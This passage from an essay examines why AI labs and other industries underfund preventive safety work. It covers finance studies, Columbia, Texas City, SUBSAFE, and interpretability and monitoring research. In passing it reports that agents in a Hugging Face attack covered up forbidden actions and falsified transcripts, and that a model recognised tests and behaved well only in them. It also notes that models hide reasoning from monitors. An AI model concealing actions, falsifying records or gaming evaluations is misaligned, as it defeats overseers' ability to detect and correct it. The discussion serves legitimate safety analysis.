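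An organisation can underfund prevention because the harm falls on others, even when the other two causes are absent. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention homeowners with fire insurance, who have too little reason to invest in prevention because the insurer pays for much of the damage. A subsidy for fire extinguishers would encourage them to invest more. Among the safety researchers, Rasmussen comes closest to this problem, arguing that competition makes managers favour short-term financial results over welfare, safety and the environment. A government can make a lab pay for more of the harm it causes, or require prevention by law.

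The wrong remedy may achieve very little. If the lab in the table's last row hired excellent auditors, they would confirm that prevention was worth $1.7 million to the lab, which would still buy too little. Making the lab pay for the whole loss would raise that value to $5 million but would not help a manager who couldn't tell whether the prevention worked. A binding commitment protects only what the lab has promised, even if that is much too small.

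### When invisible work is not worth funding

Some invisible work is not worth its cost, and uneventful years can follow useless prevention as well as useful prevention. If a unit in the worked example cut the yearly chance of the loss by only 0.02 percentage points, it would be worth $2 million, and the lab should use it for products. Accident records would be even less help in judging such small effects. Forty such units would lower the rate from 4% to 3.2%, and detecting that difference would take about 8,500 lab-years with the units and another 8,500 without them. A useless team can therefore go undetected for a very long time, and the people who know its work best may have their jobs at stake.

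The research on underfunding also warns that more spending may not bring the expected benefit. Repenning and Sterman write that few improvement programmes produce significant results, and that organisations sometimes invest without ever finding the root cause of a problem. Healy and Malhotra point out that their estimated return is an average, so the next project will prevent less damage per dollar if the government already pays for the most urgent ones. They also found no detectable reduction in damage from spending meant to improve the emergency response, such as training, but their measure of damage left out any lives it may have saved.

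Extra safety margins can backfire. Rasmussen argues that people often adapt to a new protection by taking more risk, and gives anti-lock brakes as an example. He thinks it may be safer to work close to a boundary that everyone can see than to demand a huge margin that wears away unpredictably under pressure.

A lab that turns down a safety team's request has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. But the five mechanisms work against useful and useless prevention alike, so they are a poor way to eliminate the useless kind. To tell the two apart, a lab needs evidence that doesn't require waiting for an accident. For instance, it can plant a fault in a model and see whether its testers find it. Such evidence is hard to get for research on systems that nobody has built yet, so the lab has to rely on the judgement of people who understand the work, preferably including some who would gain nothing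 from its funding.

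## Does financial pressure measurably reduce preventive work?

In most industries economists have studied, harm rises somewhat when money is tight or a target is close. It is harder to tell whether preventive work falls. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) points out that companies generally don't track how much they spend on safety. Researchers therefore infer changes in prevention from the number of injuries, accidents or violations, although injuries can also rise because people work longer hours. The main alternative is to ask managers what they would cut.

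### What finance chiefs would cut

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. They asked what the executives' companies might do if they looked likely to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter. Of the 304 whose answers count towards the main result, 79.9% agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 11.2% disagreed. Just over 55% agreed that their company might delay a new project even if this cost it a little value.

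Only 7.9% might change an accounting assumption instead. Skipping maintenance is an ordinary business decision, and one executive explained that auditors can't readily challenge those, although they can second-guess a company's accounting.

Of the profitable companies, 78.8% were willing to cut, compared with 82.9% of unprofitable companies and 86.4% of private ones, so neither profitability nor private ownership seems to remove the temptation. Technology companies were the most willing, at 90.0%, though the percentages imply that there were only about 40 of them. Many executives were worried about their own careers, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

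Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part in the survey, and they were describing a hypothetical quarter. The question also grouped research, advertising and maintenance together, so the 79.9% who agreed could include executives who would cut only advertising, and the share who would cut maintenance could be much lower. But Graham and colleagues suspect that some executives would not admit to decisions that reduce their company's value, so the survey could also understate how many would make cuts.

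### Injuries and the earnings forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for the same behaviour in US injury records. They compared companies that exactly met or barely beat analysts' earnings forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them easily. The first group is more likely to have cut back on something to reach the forecast. About one worker in 24 was injured at those companies, against one in 27 at the others, a difference of about 12%, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After allowing for other differences between the companies, the estimates range from 5% to 15%.

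The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending. This is consistent with cuts to training and supervision, which Caskey and Ozel could not observe directly. *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (Magelssen, 2017) reports that the link between injuries and narrowly beating forecasts was weaker in industries with strong unions, at companies with many government contracts, and in states where injuries raise employers' insurance costs more. However, companies don't land just above a forecast at random. A management team that runs everything close to the limit might both meet its forecasts and have more injuries.

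An effect of this size is almost invisible from inside a company. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had 353 employees. It would have about 13 injuries a year at a rate of one per 27 workers, and about 15 at one per 24. The number would commonly vary by three or four from year to year by chance, so a manager would be unlikely to notice the increase. Researchers could detect it only because they had thousands of workplaces to compare.

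### Debt and cash

Cohn and Wardlaw studied 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009, comparing each workplace with itself over time. When a company's debt rose by about 22 cents per dollar of assets, a typical variation in their data, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, so it is less likely that the injuries were causing the debt. Even so, they warn against reading this part of their study as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

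They then examined three events that suddenly changed how much cash some companies had:

- In 2004 a US law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- Credit markets froze in late 2007, which hurt companies whose debts were about to fall due.
- Oil prices swung widely throughout the period, and changed the cash available to factories whose owners also produced oil.

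Injuries generally fell at companies that gained cash and rose at those that lost it. The estimates imply that a typical improvement in cash flow reduces a company's injury rate by about 8% to 12%. The oil test covered only 19 affected companies, but the three events mostly hit different firms, so a hidden factor could explain the results only if it had produced the same pattern three times by coincidence.

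*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also found that workplace safety got worse at companies that broke the terms of their loans, after creditors gained power over them and pressed them to cut costs. But a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study's sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

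### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. An increase of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This main estimate is slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is larger and more precise when each airline is compared only with itself, which is evidence against explaining the link by some airlines having managers who are good at both profit and safety.

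Smaller airlines accounted for most of the effect. Among the six largest, profits had no clear relationship with accidents, and in the 1980s the large airlines reported more minor incidents when profits were higher. Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines, may have given them less freedom to vary their safety spending. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records, because a careful airline may report more of what goes wrong.

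Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, later found a different pattern at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to the university, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This conflicts with the idea that poorer airlines are simply more dangerous, but it resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding. Presumably managers have the most reason to cut safety spending when a small saving would meet the target, and little reason once the target is out of reach.

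### When pressure did no harm

US nuclear power is one of the best-known contrary cases. Around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half the country's reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under price regulation and found that fires, unplanned power changes and workers' radiation exposure all fell after the sales, even though the reactors generated more electricity.

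Hausman thinks competition helped because a safety incident can shut a reactor for a long time, and a reactor that isn't running earns nothing. This incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. She also notes that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that a plant near closure might have less reason to pay for repairs.

Lei and Tsai dispute the size of the improvement. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, they correct what they consider errors in the data and method and find a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which becomes statistically insignificant if 2008 and 2009 are left out. In *Comment*, Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the fears about competition did not come true. A review of deregulated industries, reported by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, likewise found no evidence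 of widespread safety lapses, and safety in US aviation and rail improved over the long term. But the review warned that rapid change, including changes in management and staffing, could create new hazards.

Private equity buyouts are a harder test because the buyers usually load the company with debt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied 244 publicly traded US companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% compared with similar workplaces. They fell less where the buyout involved more debt, as the earlier research on debt would predict, but other changes evidently outweighed the debt's effect. Executives mentioned closer monitoring throughout the company.

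Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed before the buyout. Cohn and colleagues cautiously suggest that leaving the stock market may have relieved short-term pressure. However, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang find lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, and think this is because analysts monitor them. Analysts might discourage neglect in general but encourage it in the few weeks when a company is about to miss a forecast. None of these studies tests that explanation.

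### Pressure and rare accidents

Most of these researchers counted ordinary injuries, such as sprains and falls. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) covers rarer dangers in 4,257 US coal mines. When a mine moved from a privately held company to a publicly traded one, violations that could lead only to low-probability accidents rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose about fourfold relative to the average. The most obviously dangerous violations did not increase. Coal output per hour of work rose by 13.2%.

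Coal mines became less safe under listed owners only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry argue that shareholders in a listed company can't easily tell bad luck from bad management, so its managers take risks that will probably not cause harm soon enough to reflect badly on them. Only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, and mines were not assigned to owners at random, but safety was not already getting worse before the mines changed hands. Safety also declined at listed companies, but not at private ones, when the nearest inspection office moved further away.

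### Columbia

Investigators can sometimes show how a tight budget led to a particular accident, which statistics can't do. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident to NASA's organisation as well as to the foam.

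The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Its workforce, including contractors, had fallen from about 30,000 to about 17,500. NASA had also promised to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Foam had come off on most earlier flights without causing a disaster. When a large piece came off in October 2002, managers kept launching, and the deadline for analysing the problem slipped until after Columbia had flown.

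During Columbia's final flight, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The accident investigation board concluded that managers had made engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe when they should have demanded proof that it was safe. Safety staff could have supported the engineers, but they depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding and said little in the important meetings.

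Budget cuts before the Columbia accident left fewer people to raise concerns about the foam, and the schedule meant that investigating those concerns risked delaying flights. No single cut caused the accident, and the investigation board did not argue that one had.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an old vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, published its final report in 2007.

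Cost-cutting had begun under the previous owner, Amoco. Maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999. BP set a target of cutting costs by 25% in 1999 and asked for another 25% cut for 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. Between 1998 and 2004 the central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. Some operators on duty that day had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Amoco and BP had also passed up several chances to replace the vent with a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely.

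Meanwhile, the refinery's recorded injury rate had been falling and was well below the industry average, although three workers died there in 2004. The rate mostly reflected small accidents, such as trips and cuts, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. A separate panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker examined all five of BP's US refineries and found that BP had mistakenly taken improving injury rates as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

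The Baker panel found that BP had not always provided the resources that safety needed, but it didn't have enough information to conclude that the company had ever deliberately withheld them to save money. The Chemical Safety Board was readier than the panel to blame the cuts. Both findings are consistent with BP's managers having cut budgets without knowing which dangers they were increasing.

Texas City also weakens the evidence from injury counts. If injuries can fall while the risk of an explosion rises, then the drop in injuries after private equity buyouts and the rise at indebted companies may both be weak evidence about catastrophes. The violations Gilje and Wittry studied are a better measure of rare dangers, though they come from a single industry.

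### How far this carries over to AI labs

Nobody could yet repeat these studies on AI labs. Rose had 726 yearly airline records and still found fatal accidents too rare to analyse precisely, at about one per airline every six years. There are only a handful of leading labs, and serious incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are few and unlike one another. The best studies also compare a workplace with itself over several years, which makes sense if it stays much the same, but a year later a lab may have different models, different managers and several times the revenue.

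The labs' pressure is different too. The companies Cohn and Wardlaw studied were short of cash, whereas Anthropic has plenty. Extra cash does not help a safety team much if the lab cannot buy enough chips, or if it uses every new chip for a model that has to beat a rival's. In this respect a lab is more like NASA, whose managers worried about a deadline, not bankruptcy. OpenAI's emphasis on revenue before its share sale looks more like the earnings targets in Graham and colleagues' survey.

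Rapid growth may itself be dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw mention that fast-growing companies can have more injuries because their staff are inexperienced or overworked, and they had to rule this out as an explanation for their results. At an AI lab, this effect could be one of the main ones, and it would not appear as a budget cut.

The effects at labs could be larger or smaller than in other industries, partly because regulation differs. Airlines, mines and reactors have experienced inspectors who can stop work, while oversight of labs is newer and lighter. If Rose and Hausman are right that regulators matter, labs have more freedom to cut prevention than a large airline or a reactor's owner. But many people join labs because they care about safety, and they may resist cuts that would go through at a refinery.

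The direction of the findings probably applies to testing and monitoring, which resemble maintenance and inspection, but the percentages don't. We can't tell from a 10% rise in injuries how much prevention a company cut, so we can't compare that figure with the 1–2% of compute that Superalignment reportedly received. There is even less evidence about research on future systems. Cohn and Wardlaw could detect the effects of debt within two years, but neglecting alignment research might cause no visible harm for much longer. The closest evidence is the finance chiefs' willingness to cut discretionary spending, which included research of every kind.

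Labs could still use Gilje and Wittry's method of counting lapses instead of accidents. A lab could record each test it shortened or skipped before a launch, each alarm nobody answered in time, and each safety experiment whose chips it gave to another project. These events are common enough for the lab to compare how often they happen in calm and hurried quarters.

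## Which kinds of safety work keep their funding?

Some safety work has grown along with the labs. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method began as alignment research on how to give a model a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. It also turned models that only continued a piece of text into usable chatbots, so any lab that sells a chatbot now has a reason to fund it.

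A lab would train its models to satisfy human preferences even if it cared nothing about safety, so its spending on this training is poor evidence of what it will pay for safety alone. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that people prefer intelligent assistants, so a model that better satisfies human preferences may be much more capable as well as less likely to do something hazardous.

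Other safety teams also have two jobs. Anthropic's *Alignment* page says its alignment team studies the risks of future models and designs the persona of its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies how AI affects people and uses the results to improve products. Doing product work probably protects these teams better than it protects each of their projects, because a manager could keep the product work and drop the rest without closing the team.

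### Work that outsiders notice

Misuse filters, defences against hacking and monitoring of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) don't always improve a product, but customers, attackers or regulators tend to notice when these safeguards fail.

Labs are still investing in filters. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. It built an automated system and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A project with a deadline and a clear benchmark is easy to defend when budgets are set. One Google team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff imitated people trying to misuse the company's products, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

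Work on hacking also produces results that people outside the lab can see. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page advertises a service that looks for security flaws in open-source projects that sign up. Those projects' maintainers can count the flaws it finds. The service presumably also helps Anthropic show what its models can do.

Monitoring has benefited from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wrote in its report on the attack that the system it now uses to monitor its agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system wasn't running at the time, as Henry (2026) emphasises in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. Google has given the agent in its Chrome browser a separate model that can veto any action that doesn't match what the user wanted. Governments are also interested in monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute explained in its *Technical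 primer* (2026) why people need to be able to tell what AI systems are doing, and warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective.

These examples show that labs do this work, but not how much they spend on it. The best available figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical and safety researchers used chips of average cost, safety work would account for roughly $580 million of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure for future models in the first half of the year. However, the estimate combines all safety work, so it can't show whether filters are gaining resources at the expense of research on future systems. It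 also can't be compared with the 1–2% that Superalignment reportedly received, because that was one team's share of the whole company's compute.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, which people can directly see only as long lists of numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that they could succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Few customers would ask for this research, so it is a good test of whether a lab will support work with little commercial demand.

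In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is keeping some basic science, including research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

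One of the team's reasons is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity might catch what the text leaves out.

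The team also has real incidents to explain. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The Hugging Face investigation shows the limits of reading transcripts. The research groups METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful but small falsifications. Henry found neither "interpretability" nor "activation" in METR's 91-page report.

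A complete account of a model has proved difficult to produce, but translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be practical. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description carried. Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked them by other methods. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the technique to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey does not yet consider monitors that read internal activity reliable enough to be the main defence, but they can already help catch problems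 that a model's text doesn't reveal.

### Losing ground, or learning what works?

A pessimist could see this as a sign that long-range work is losing support. Eighteen months is a short horizon for research that might one day help control much stronger systems, and the announcement came weeks after Anthropic listed its shares. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman seemed to move in a similar direction in May 2024, when they answered Jan Leike's criticism by saying that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn's inference that they favoured testing current models over theory about future ones is reasonable, although they do not rank the two in the sentences Axios quotes.

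Superalignment no longer exists, but Anthropic's interpretability researchers still have a team and have moved from one kind of safety work to another. They explain the change mostly in terms of what they can now achieve.

The best support for that explanation comes from a competitor, Google DeepMind. Its team announced much the same change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and described its disappointments in detail. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can understand. It expected detectors built from these features to work better in unfamiliar situations, but the detectors mostly didn't. The team still found the method useful for discovering things it had not thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

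They contrast this with a success at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's team partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective method came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not require understanding the whole model.

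Google DeepMind's team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. Even a patient funder has reason to share this preference, because a safety result is of little use if it arrives after the system it was meant for. Commercial impatience also leads a lab to fund quick results, so the two motives can be hard to tell apart.

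The change at Anthropic looks more like a sound response to evidence than a retreat under pressure. Two labs with very different finances reached similar conclusions, and one published the failures that persuaded it. This isn't conclusive, because researchers at both labs work among colleagues racing to release models, and that may affect which arguments they find convincing.

A choice that is right for each team can still leave the field with too little long-range work. Google DeepMind argues only that an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the practical approach. It calls full understanding one bet among several and can't rule out that this bet would succeed with more time and investment. If every lab's team follows the same advice, there may be nobody left to pursue full understanding. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that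 Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers for such predictions steers them away from important discoveries. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

Full understanding may also be closer than either team thinks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on reading networks directly because they misread early evidence. Individual neurons in one well-known image model had seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and almost none in its last layer made sense. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to does not yet explain how a whole model reaches a decision.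 But if the hypothesis is right, the two labs turned away from full understanding just as it was becoming more achievable.

### When safety scores rise by themselves

A manager choosing between two equally useful safety projects will find it easier to approve the one that also improves the product. If managers made this choice often enough, they would crowd out safety work that doesn't improve the product, much as workers who get a bonus for a measurable task pay less attention to one that can't be measured. The way a lab measures safety could make this worse.

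In 2024 Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare models, measure anything different from general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between the models as possible. It captured about 71%. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

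| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to break its rules | −31.4% |
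| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, a typical capability test would have a correlation of roughly 84% with the capability score, because the score captures about 71% of the variation and the square root of 0.71 is about 0.84. The top four safety benchmarks in the table tracked general ability about as closely as capability tests did. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem to some degree. A lab could then present a more capable model as progress on safety, a danger Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

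Relying on such benchmarks puts safety funding at risk, because a lab could cut its safety team and its safety scores could keep rising. The scores would not show what the team had contributed, and the lab might even conclude that the team was unnecessary.

The study has limits. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, even if the improvement came only from making the model larger. An experiment that compares two ways of supervising the same model can use a test like QuALITY fairly, because the model's ability stays fixed. Ren and colleagues accept this, but reply that researchers tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. They did not cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. They studied test scores rather than budgets, so they did not show that any lab had moved money away from less marketable work.

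Google's practice since then is mildly encouraging. The study had criticised Google DeepMind for presenting a bias test as a safety metric when it mostly measured ability. In its 2026 report, Google instead highlights that Gemini 3 is less sycophantic, better protected against use in cyberattacks, and more resistant to hidden instructions in the material it reads. The study found that more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that was useful for hacking, so improvements in those areas are less likely to be by-products of greater capability. A newer problem, shown by Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0%, is that a more capable model can get a perfect result because it recognises the test. The score is then misleading about both the model's safety and who deserves credit for it.

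### A claim that could be tested

These cases suggest that safety work keeps its share of a lab's staff and compute if, within about 18 months, it improves a product or produces a result that a customer, regulator or attacker would notice, and that its share shrinks if it does neither.

A fair test of the claim needs cases other than the ones that suggested it. Someone would have to sort a lab's safety projects by these criteria, then check two years later which had kept their share of staff and compute. If the long-range projects had kept theirs about as often as the others, the claim would be wrong. A lab could do this with its own records, but outsiders would need Anthropic's 6% broken down by type of work.

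Some cases already don't fit the claim. Twitter's and Microsoft's ethics teams lost their jobs even though their work had visible results. The best counterexample so far is Anthropic, which funded several years of research aimed at fully understanding its models even though no product depended on it. The research may have helped with recruitment and reputation, and the company was growing fast enough to afford it, but neither makes it the kind of work that should last if the claim is right.

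OpenAI may provide another counterexample. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the company discussed buying or working with Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. If OpenAI funded that research for years with nothing to sell, it would seriously weaken the claim. But so far there have only been talks, and the research might have commercial value anyway, since a lab that understood its models' neurons could probably build better models.

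## What has protected preventive work in other industries?

Preventive work has survived pressure best where the managers responsible for cost and schedule could not cut it on their own. The US Navy has run a strict submarine safety programme since 1963, and the owners of American reactors have set aside tens of billions of dollars that they can spend on little except dismantling their plants. Protection has been weaker where a company could vouch for itself or where the people who promised money could take it back.

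### The Navy's SUBSAFE programme

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's explanation. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. Of those tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints on the whole submarine. The Navy believes at least one joint gave way. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

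The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out and bring the submarine back up after a flood. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, three independent offices must agree that it is fit: the programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule as well as safety; the technical authority, which sets the engineering standards and decides on any exceptions; and the safety office, which audits the work. Each can block certification until the others have dealt with its objection.

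Workers have to sign a record of each job, and inspectors check the records. If a record is missing, the Navy won't certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The burden of proof therefore falls on the people who want to sail, whereas before the Columbia accident NASA's managers put it on the engineers who were worried.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented. The military news service DVIDS reported in 2019 that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

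The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because 13 of the 16 earlier losses happened before the end of 1944. From 1945 until Thresher, the Navy lost only three, or about one every six years. At that slower rate it would have expected to lose six or seven more by 2003, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1%. Safety clearly improved, but better designs and training probably explain part of the improvement, since the Navy changed much else after 1963. SUBSAFE also doesn't cover dangers outside its remit. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami, and the Navy scrapped the submarine because repairs would have cost too much.

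Complacency nearly undermined the programme. In the mid-1980s a senior review group found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up the independent safety office in September 1985, after more than 20 years without one, and the office's audits helped to expose the problem. At annual training, staff now listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

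SUBSAFE's officials can refuse to certify a submarine, but they do not control how many engineers the Navy employs. After 1998 the organisation that runs the programme hired more than 1,000 engineers, a net gain of 300. In 2003 Sullivan was still worried that compulsory downsizing would leave too few people to oversee construction and maintenance properly. The Navy's leaders or Congress could slowly weaken SUBSAFE by cutting staff, even though a programme manager cannot undo it.

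### NASA's technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended something similar for NASA, an independent engineering authority that would set the space shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by Warwick.

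The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, expected NASA's caution to fade. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* quotes him predicting that "cost and schedule pressures" would return within 12 to 18 months. He wanted engineers to have a regular way to raise problems by then, without relying on a senior manager to step in.

NASA first considered a decentralised design. In December 2003 its inspector general warned in a letter (excerpted in Cowing, 2003) that this design was inconsistent with the board's report. NASA then created an authority with its own funding and chain of command, and an outside task group judged that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. About a year later, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had the agency reorganise the authority. Engineering departments at NASA's centres now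 hold much of this authority, and it is still separate from the managers of each programme.

The authority faced a serious test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they worried that foam could still break off the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. The two officials did not appeal, because the astronauts could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

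The new rules let two senior people object to the launch without proving that disaster was likely, and required the administrator to take responsibility for overruling them. The launch still went ahead. SUBSAFE gives an objector more power, because an unresolved objection holds up the certification.

The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia without another loss are weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely. NASA's decision in August 2024 to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home from the space station without its two astronauts is somewhat better evidence. Managers made that choice because engineers could not agree that the capsule's thrusters were safe enough, even though it was expensive and embarrassing.

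### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The operators realised that an accident at one company's plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO describes how it works in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

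INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from its 22 members' dues. Roughly every two years, it sends a team that includes people from other operators to evaluate each plant. The team compares the plant with standards that often go beyond the law, and INPO gives the plant an overall numerical score. If an operator doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it up with the operator's chief executive and then the board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

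The score also affects a company's insurance premiums. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), this insurer provides essentially all the property cover for American nuclear utilities. A badly run plant therefore can't easily find a more lenient insurer, and the other operators have a direct interest in its repairs because they share the cost of its accidents.

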